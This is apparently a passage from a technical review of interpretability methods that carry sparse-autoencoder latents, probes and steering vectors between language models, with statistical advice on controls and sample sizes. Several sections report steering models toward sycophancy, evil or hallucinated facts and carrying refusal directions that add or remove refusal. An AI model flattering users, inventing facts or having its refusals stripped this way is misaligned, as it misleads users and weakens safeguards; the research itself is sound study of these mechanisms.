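In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) had used one randomly chosen model's encoder at each training step instead of a joint vote. That encoder supplies the firing values, and every model's decoder reconstructs its own model's activations from them. Thasarathan and colleagues trained 6,144 latents on three image models and gave each latent two scores. Firing entropy is 1 if the latent fires equally often in all three models. The co-firing proportion is the share of the latent's firings in one model that occur on image patches where it also fires in the other two.

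The co-firing proportion is a much stricter score than the entropy. A latent that fires on 100 patches in each model, but never on the same patch, has an entropy of 1 and a co-firing proportion of 0. More than 1,000 latents had the highest entropy. Among the 1,000 latents that contributed most to the reconstruction, the average co-firing proportion was 0.31, and only roughly the first hundred were above 0.5. Thasarathan and colleagues also found that latents which co-fired more often were more important for reconstruction (a correlation of 0.63). That could be partly because both quantities rise when a latent fires more often.

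They also compared the universal dictionary with autoencoders trained separately for each model. Only 23 to 38 per cent of the universal dictionary's latents had a counterpart in the separate autoencoders with a cosine similarity above 0.5. This is either because joint training finds common features that separate training misses or because it combines features that separate training would keep apart, and the cosine similarities are not enough to tell which.

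### How sample size changes the labels

Ognev and colleagues also sorted latents by which models used them. A model counts as using a latent if it selects that latent, on its own, at 0.1 per cent of positions or more. They call a latent "consensus" if all four models use it and "specific" if only one does.

They sorted the latents first on 20,000 positions and then on 100,000. In the second sorting, 92 per cent of the consensus latents kept their label, but only 22 per cent of the 1,397 specific latents did. Another 36 per cent of the specific latents turned out to be used by several models, and the remaining 42 per cent fell below the threshold in every model.

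Chance can explain much of this. With 20,000 positions, the threshold is 20 selections. A latent whose true rate is exactly 0.1 per cent will be selected about 20 times, give or take four or five, so it has roughly an even chance of reaching the threshold in each model. If chance acted independently in the four models, the latent would reach the threshold in exactly one of them 25 per cent of the time, and would then count as "specific" even though all four models use it equally.

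Even with a larger sample, 66 specific latents still had little or no measurable correlation with the other models under joint selection after the second sorting. Ognev and colleagues recomputed their firing values without selection and found that 41 of them responded in other models too. Only 24 latents, or 0.07 per cent of the dictionary, responded in just one model, and 21 of those belonged to Gemma.

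The consensus label is more stable, but it is a weak claim. It requires each model to use the latent often enough, though the models can use it on different tokens. The latent's firing correlation or top-50 overlap shows whether they use it on the same tokens.

### What the cross-reconstruction loss changes

In an earlier and smaller version of the experiment, Ognev and colleagues trained the dictionary without the cross-model error:

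| | With cross-model error | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Own-model fit, as a share of separate autoencoders | 0.945 | 0.943 |
| Variance explained from another model's firing values | 0.602 | 0.042 |
| Median firing correlation | 0.874 | 0.698 |
| Top-50 positions common to all four models | 20 | 10 |

How well a shared dictionary reconstructs each model is therefore almost no evidence about whether its latents correspond between models. A dictionary could reconstruct all four models as well as their separate autoencoders do, even if latent 4,217 represented something different in each model.

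The cross-model fit collapses, but the firing correlation falls much less, possibly because correlation ignores scale. Suppose latent 1 always fires twice as strongly in Llama as in Qwen, and latent 2 half as strongly. Each latent has a correlation of 1 between the models, but Llama's firing values give Qwen's decoder the latents in the wrong proportions. The joint vote remained in place and may also have limited the fall in correlation.

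### The charge of circularity

If training rewards agreement, finding agreement afterwards may prove little. Ognev and colleagues reply that they never trained for one of their three criteria, that a latent should mean the same thing in every model. This is a fair but partial answer, because when a latent fires similarly across models, its descriptions tend to be similar too.

They also point to measurements that do not depend on joint selection, such as the top-50 overlap and the test with no selection. Some rare latents also have the same 15 strongest positions in all four models. Latent 8319, for instance, fires about 50 times in 100,000 positions, and its strongest activations are on the word "free" in every model. These measurements remove the effect of the vote, but not the effect of training the encoders together.

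A related objection is that separate decoders may line up only the numbering of the latents. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* makes this criticism of SPARC and the universal autoencoder, and it could also apply to SharedSAE, which has separate decoders too. One reply is to compare the geometry of the decoder directions, which no vote affects. On the latents that all four models use, the SVCCA score between models was 0.34, compared with 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the pairing. Ognev and colleagues describe this evidence as weaker than the evidence from firing.

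Their main reply is an experiment in which they trained the dictionary on three models, froze it, and then trained only an encoder and a decoder for the fourth. Because the dictionary was frozen, the original latents could not adjust to the fourth model. They repeated this with each model as the fourth and got the same median correlation (0.785) and top-50 overlap (31.5) as when they trained the dictionary on all four together.

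However, the new encoder still learns from the latents that the original models select, so agreement remains a target of training. A simpler method, which fits a linear map from Gemma's activations to Qwen's and then applies Qwen's encoder, reached a median correlation of 0.722, compared with 0.785 for a trained Gemma encoder. Much of the agreement on single latents may therefore come from a good linear map between the two spaces, which would carry over many directions whether or not Gemma treats them as separate features. Repeating the experiment with random mixtures of latents as targets would test this. If a new encoder learned those equally well, the high correlations would be evidence of similar spaces, not of shared individual features.

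## What to test before carrying over a probe, a steering vector or an edit

SharedSAE's latents for month names could not steer any of its four models, no matter how well their firing agreed. How similar two latents must be depends on their intended use, so that use should determine the tests.

For a probe, the property must be readable along the carried direction in the target model, on examples that played no part in building or choosing the probe. The target model doesn't have to use that direction for anything. For example, the correctness probes that Usama and Chang transferred are acceptable as probes even though what they read barely affected the answers.

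A steering vector must have the same effect in both models at matched strength, with similar side effects. An edit must meet stricter conditions. Deleting latent 4,217 to stop a behaviour, for example, must change that behaviour in the target model and leave other behaviour as it was. The edit also fails if another latent compensates for the deletion, as backup heads in GPT-2 did when the main heads were removed.

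### Different directions for reading and steering

Suppose that the average activation for true statements differs from the average for false ones by (1, 1). Within each group, the first coordinate has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1. A good probe gives little weight to the first coordinate, because most of its variation is unrelated to truth. Dividing each coordinate of the difference by its variance gives the probe (0.11, 1). But turning a typical false statement's activation into a typical true one's requires adding the whole difference, (1, 1). The cosine between these two directions is 0.78.

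Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the best directions for probing and steering differed in three language models from different developers. They tested a range of directions between the two extremes, for truthfulness and for sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best steering directions were closer to the plain difference of averages than the best probes were. A latent that makes a good probe may therefore not be the right one to steer with, even in the same model.

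The distinction matters again when a direction moves to another model. Let M_AB be the matrix that best predicts model B's activations from model A's, and M_BA the matrix for the reverse. Then

steering direction in B = M_AB · (steering direction in A)

probe in B = M_BAᵀ · (probe in A).

A steering direction is a change in activations, so the map from A to B applies to it directly. A probe scores A's activations, so using it on B requires mapping B's activations back into A's space. If B's activations equal A's with the first coordinate tripled, the steering direction (1, 1) becomes (3, 1), but the probe (1, 1) becomes (0.33, 1), and the cosine between the results is 0.6. The two methods give the same direction for every vector only when the map is a rotation, possibly with uniform scaling.

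### How well carried directions work

Sadeghi and Becker used these rules to carry probes and steering directions between their three models, fitting the maps on neutral text without labels. A carried probe kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance performance of the target's own probe. For instance, if the target's own probe scores 0.90 where chance is 0.5, a carried probe that scores 0.84 has kept 0.34/0.40 = 85 per cent. Steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 comparisons.

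They compared all steering directions at strengths that produced the same side effect, measured as KL divergence on neutral sentences, so no direction could score better just because it was applied more strongly. They caution that two directions with equal effects on neutral text may still disrupt a particular task to different degrees.

Averages can hide failures here as well. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) trained linear maps between smaller and larger models of the same family. A probe trained on Pythia-70M and carried to Pythia-160M without retraining was about as accurate as one trained on Pythia-160M. Steering vectors that change the language of a response were carried between two Gemma models. They worked nearly as well as the target model's own vectors for some languages, but hardly worked for others.

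Why do some transfers fail? Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, attribute much of the variation to the text used to fit the map. They tested 11 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, in all 110 ordered pairs. They carried a refusal direction, a direction that picks out correct answers, and a sentiment probe. For the first two they report recovery, the share of the target's own effect that the carried direction reproduces:

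recovery = (carried effect − baseline) / (native effect − baseline).

If a model refuses 5 per cent of harmless requests normally, 55 per cent with its own refusal direction and 32 per cent with one carried over from another model, its own direction adds 50 percentage points and the carried one adds 27. Recovery is therefore 27/50 = 54 per cent.

| Text used to fit the map | Adding refusal | Removing refusal | Correct answers, TruthfulQA | Correct answers, ARC | Sentiment accuracy |
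|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics only | 2% | 4% | 15% | −66% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 71% | 77% | 16% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and prompts of the relevant kind | 102% | 82% | 98% | 88% | 89.6% |
| No map, random direction | 1% | −1% | −6% | −150% | 52.2% |

A map learns little about directions along which its training text doesn't vary. For refusal, adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to that text raised average recovery to 102 per cent. The ordinary questions already included 600 from ARC, a science exam, yet recovery on ARC was only 16 per cent. The direction for correct answers is applied to a question together with a candidate answer, and the map was trained only on questions.

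The 102 per cent result for refusal has limited practical value because, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, anyone with those harmful and harmless prompts could run them through the target and compute its own refusal direction. Mapping a direction saves more work for correctness and sentiment, where building one requires labels. The refusal result does show that the source's direction corresponds to something that controls refusal in the target, because the random controls had almost no effect. Armstrong and colleagues cite an earlier study of a misalignment direction, by Syed (2026), that would have looked like a success without a random control, but random directions changed behaviour about as much as the mapped one.

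### Persona vectors and the exclusivity score

Jiralerspong and Bricken, in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used a shared dictionary in place of a direct map. They started with three persona vectors in Llama, which are directions for character traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate, or make things up. For each vector v they found the ten latents in the shared group whose Llama directions had the highest cosines with it, w₁ to w₁₀. They then averaged the same latents' Qwen directions:

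v(Qwen) = Σ w_i·d_i(Qwen) / Σ w_i.

The last step rescaled the result to the length of the original vector. When Qwen was steered with the carried-over sycophancy vector, its replies flattered the user much as Llama's did. With the hallucination vector, both models produced made-up Nobel Prize winners.

No single latent matched any of the three vectors well. The highest cosines were 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for hallucination. The ten latents for hallucination included ones for formal writing, corporate language, and colons in structured data. But ten weak matches can add up to a strong one. If the ten directions for evil were at right angles to one another, their weighted average would have a cosine of about 0.85 with the original vector.

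This is evidence that the crosscoder aligned the two spaces reasonably well, but only weak evidence about any one of the ten latents. If the ten Qwen directions were at right angles and equally weighted, and two of them represented something quite different from their Llama counterparts, their average would still have a cosine of 0.8 with the correct average and would probably steer Qwen in much the same way. The researchers judged the transfers from sample answers. Comparing the transferred vectors with vectors built from ten randomly chosen shared latents would show how much the choice of latents contributed.

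The exclusivity score applies to a single latent. Jiralerspong and Bricken carry the latent's direction to the other model with their linear map instead of the crosscoder, and steer both models at strengths from 0 to 10 on three open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?" A language model rates the similarity of the two models' behaviour from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. Jiralerspong and Bricken left out latents with no clear effect in the first model, since those would look exclusive for the wrong reason.

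Latent 41466 made Llama talk about floating islands, but its mapped direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". The latent therefore received a similarity score of 1 and the highest exclusivity score, 5. Qwen can presumably write about floating islands too, so this result is evidence about the direction and the map, not about whether Qwen has the concept. The printed formula also adds the map's constant vector to the direction, although the constant should cancel when mapping a change in activation. If the experiments used the formula as printed, all the mapped directions shared a component. That might be why Qwen repeated "the user" for three of the five latents in the published examples, though models often repeat themselves when steered too hard.

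A high similarity score isn't enough for steering either. The judge is instructed to ignore incoherent text and the strength at which a behaviour first appears. Latent 118698, for legal time limits and problems, received the top score of 5 because both models became fixated on the word "problem", but Qwen's output was mostly gibberish at the strength where this happened.

In a more informative test of a few latents, the researchers steered both models over a range of strengths and had the answers to 30 prompts rated for viewpoint and coherence. A latent for American exceptionalism strongly affected Llama's answers but not Qwen's, and one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party affected Qwen's but hardly Llama's. Each model stayed coherent over the range where its own latent worked. The researchers selected these cases, and most latents in the exclusive groups did not correspond to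 a meaningful difference in behaviour.

### Two studies of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities, and a crosscoder trained on the versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning can suggest which latents are responsible. Two 2026 studies that used this approach got very different results.

Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained to call external tools. With a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, they looked for latents in the trained model's group that fired often on tool-use text and rarely on other text, and then amplified them:

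h′ = h + (α − 1)·f_j(x)·d_j.

Amplifying a latent with α = 32 adds 31 times its normal contribution. Amplifying one latent raised the rate at which the model named a suitable tool by 65 percentage points (95% confidence interval 48 to 82).

In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo compared Qwen3-4B with a version trained on mathematics. They found latents that seemed specific to the math-trained model and reappeared when they retrained the crosscoder with other seeds. But removing those latents had no detectable effect on the task beyond that of a random control of matched magnitude.

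| | Tool use | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | amplify a latent | remove latents |
| Sample | 40 prompts per setting | 100 paired comparisons |
| Random control of equal size | no | yes |
| Result | +65 points | no detectable specific effect |

The two results are compatible. Amplifying a latent can produce a behaviour even if the model normally produces it by other means, in which case removing the latent changes little. Tool calls also have a fixed format, which a single direction may control more easily than it could control mathematical reasoning. The relevant test for an edit is removal, which Shportko and colleagues did not run.

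Shportko and colleagues' amplification result also needs a random control more than most do. Passing the trained model's activations through a crosscoder, without singling out any latent, raised its rate of correct tool choice from 19 to 50 per cent on average, so some of the 65 points might come from disturbing the model in any way rather than from the chosen latents. They also steered with latents reserved for the base model and found no effect, but this can't serve as the control because those latents have no direction in the trained model, so steering with them added nothing to the activation. They describe that experiment as a check on their code.

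More than one latent produced the effect. A single shared latent gave a gain of 32.5 points, and a single latent from an ordinary crosscoder gave 47.5. With only 40 prompts, the confidence intervals overlap widely. The researchers report the best result over several strengths and have not repeated it on new prompts.

The published example shows another problem with the measure, which counted a response to a made-up request as a success. The prompt listed seven tools but, as reproduced, contained no task. The unsteered model reasonably responded with a question about what the user wanted. The steered model made up a request to split a list into chunks, then called the right tool for it.

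The base model's rate of correct tool choice also rose, from 0 to 6.8 per cent on average, when its activations passed through the crosscoders, without any training. It never produced the required format. Shportko and colleagues call this capability spillover and attribute it to the shared latents. If the encoder was also receiving the trained model's activations, some of the ability could have come directly from them. In either case, the shared latents seem to carry part of what the training added, so deleting only the exclusive latent would probably leave that part in place.

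Fujisawa and Kondo had better controls. In one, they gave 12 crosscoders identical activations on both sides, and none found any latents specific to one side. In another, the activations on the two sides came from the same base model but from separate halves of the data. This produced 50 to 200 times as many apparently specific latents as the real comparison, with similar stability across seeds. Latents can therefore look specific to one side and recur reliably across seeds even when both sides come from the same model.

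The negative result is also limited by the number of prompts. Suppose each answer is scored as correct or incorrect, and removing the latents gives a different score from removing the control on 20 per cent of prompts. With 100 prompts, an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in accuracy of about 12 percentage points. With 40 prompts, the difference would have to be about 18 points. Either experiment would usually miss a true effect of 5 points, so "not detectably task-causal" is the right wording.

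### A causal score for each latent

The relative indirect effect offers a way to compare a latent's causal importance between models. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, developed it to follow latents through training, with crosscoders for two or three checkpoints (saved versions) of the same model. Their tasks involve grammar, such as choosing the verb form that agrees with a subject. For each prompt they calculate

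m = ln p(wrong word) − ln p(correct word).

The indirect effect of a latent is the change in m when its firing value becomes zero. If removal lowers the probability of the correct word from 0.6 to 0.5 and raises that of the wrong word from 0.3 to 0.4, m goes from −0.69 to −0.22, and the indirect effect is 0.47. A positive value means that the latent was helping. The relative indirect effect of the second checkpoint is then

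|IE₂| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂|).

If the latent's indirect effect is 0.47 at the first checkpoint and 0.10 at the second, the score is the second checkpoint's share of the total, 0.10/0.57 ≈ 0.18, so the latent matters mostly at the first. With three checkpoints, each gets its own share. In Pythia-1B, a latent for the word "man" had shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training. A latent for prepositions had a share of 0.99 at 286 billion tokens.

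Unlike decoder length, this score depends on what a latent does to the output. It also requires no map and no common vocabulary, because each model needs only a correct and a wrong word of its own. But the ratio discards information that a transfer needs:

| Effect in first model | Effect in second model | Relative indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.5 |

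In the second row, the latent helps one model and hurts the other, and in the third it barely affects either. Bayazit and colleagues avoid the problem in the third row by concentrating on the latents with the largest effects. For a decision about one latent, reporting both indirect effects with their signs is better. Bayazit and colleagues also estimate the effects from gradients to save computation, so an important latent should still be ablated to measure its effect directly.

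### Choosing among thousands of latents

The crosscoder for Llama and Qwen has 131,072 latents. If none of them had any effect, about 6,550 would still pass a test at the 5 per cent level. If 1,000 latents have a real effect and the test detects 80 per cent of them, those 800 pass along with about 6,500 others, so 89 per cent of the latents that pass are false discoveries.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected proportion of false discoveries. For a limit of 5 per cent, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than k × 0.05/131,072. The first k latents pass. If 800 latents pass, the cut-off is about 0.0003.

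Reaching such small p-values takes many random controls. Even if a latent's effect exceeds those of all 100 random controls, its p-value can't be lower than 1/101, or about 0.01. Reaching 0.0003 would require more than 3,300 controls for every latent. It is more practical to choose perhaps 20 candidates with a quick score and test only those on new data. A correction for 20 tests requires a p-value of at most 0.0025, which needs about 400 controls per latent.

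The new data are essential because selecting for large measured effects exaggerates them. If 1,000 latents had no effect and each were tested on a few dozen prompts with a standard error of 8 points, the largest measured effect would typically be about 26 points. On fresh prompts, that latent's measured effect would average zero. Sadeghi and Becker guarded against this by choosing their best steering direction on one part of the data and requiring it to beat the standard direction by at least 10 per cent on another.

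The unit of sampling must also match the claim. If the claim is about models in general, 110 pairs from 11 models aren't 110 independent observations, because each model appears in 20 of them. Armstrong and colleagues therefore resampled models instead of pairs, which made their confidence intervals two to three times wider.

Failing to find a difference between two latents is not evidence that they are the same, since a small enough experiment would miss any difference. A claim that they are the same also requires deciding beforehand how large a difference would be tolerable, then showing that the true difference is smaller. Suppose the limit is 10 percentage points in either direction, and a latent's steering effect is 3 points larger in one model than in the other. If the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from −2 to 8, it lies within the limits, and the effects are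 equivalent at the 5 per cent level. If it runs from −7 to 13, the result is inconclusive.

Sadeghi and Becker set such limits before their experiments. A carried-over direction counted as strongly shared if it kept at least 80 per cent of the native effect, and as weakly shared if it kept less than 50 per cent. Probes kept a larger share than steering directions did in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but despite this consistent tendency, nine comparisons were inconclusive.

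### A procedure for one latent

Suppose somebody wants to reuse latent 4,217, which encourages excessive praise in model A, in model B, a finetuned version of A. The numbers in this example are invented. If the two models had been trained separately, the first step would be to fit a map between their activations, using text that includes plenty of praise.

1. Check the label. The latent's decoder lengths are 2.0 and 1.9, and the cosine between its directions is 0.94. This is only a screen. In the toy model of *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, at least 98 per cent of latents had a partner in another run with a cosine above 0.5, although the effects of components did not carry over reliably.

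2. Apply latent scaling in both directions, with firing values that come from one model at a time. When the latent fires in A, B has 0.93 times as much of the feature. When it fires in B, A has only 0.55 times as much. Unrelated latents of similar frequency score about 0.2. B therefore has the feature wherever A does, but seems also to use it on text where A does so weakly or not at all.

3. Compare solo firing. The correlation between the two models is 0.81, while the closest wrong candidate, a latent for polite thanks, reaches 0.45.

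4. Look for the latent in dictionaries trained from other seeds. It recurs in nine of ten, although a real but rare latent could fail this step.

5. Remove the latent from each model and compare the effect with that of removing other latents that fire as often and contribute as much. Excessive praise falls by 24 points in A and 21 in B, against 2 for the controls. Accuracy on unrelated tasks changes by less than 1 point in both. Then look for backups as Gong and colleagues did, by removing the likeliest substitutes, such as the latent for polite thanks, with and without latent 4,217 in place.

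6. Steer both models at several strengths, and record the side effect on neutral text along with the change in praise.

| Strength | Change in A | KL divergence in A | Change in B | KL divergence in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +20 points | 0.04 | +10 points | 0.01 |
| 2 | +35 points | 0.15 | +21 points | 0.04 |
| 4 | +30 points | 0.90 | +36 points | 0.16 |

At an equal side effect of 0.04, the latent changes praise by about the same amount in the two models, 20 and 21 points. It looks half as effective in B at strength 1, but this may be because B's activations are larger, so the same vector changes them proportionally less. Strength 4 is too much for A, because the side effect is large and the change in praise has begun to shrink.

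Few people need all six steps:

| Step | Probe | Steering vector | Edit | Claim of a universal feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label check | screen | screen | screen | screen |
| Scaling in both directions | optional | optional | needed | needed |
| Solo firing agreement | needed | optional | needed | needed |
| Seed recurrence | optional | optional | optional | needed |
| Matched ablation | – | optional | needed | needed |
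| Steering dose curve | – | needed | optional | optional |

Anyone using the latent as a probe relies on when it fires in B, and must also test it on labelled examples from B, including cases that separate praise from politeness. Steering adds the direction whether or not the latent would have fired, so firing agreement matters less and the dose curve is the direct test. An edit acts only where the latent fires, so both firing and effect matter. In this example, deleting the latent from B would also affect text on which A hardly uses the feature, so the tests for side effects should include such text. Testing for seed recurrence is optional for all three uses, because a direction can work even if another dictionary would have divided the space differently.

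A test of the whole set is enough when the decision concerns the whole set. For example, Chen and colleagues carried an entire dictionary from a small Pythia model to a larger one and used it as the starting point for further training. At high levels of accuracy, this matched the quality of training from scratch with roughly 30 to 50 per cent less computation. Some latents must have been badly matched at first, but training could correct them, and the saving did not depend on which ones they were. Similarly, if the carried sycophancy persona vector works in Qwen as a single vector, its user doesn't need to know whether all ten latents correspond, unless someone reuses one of them separately.
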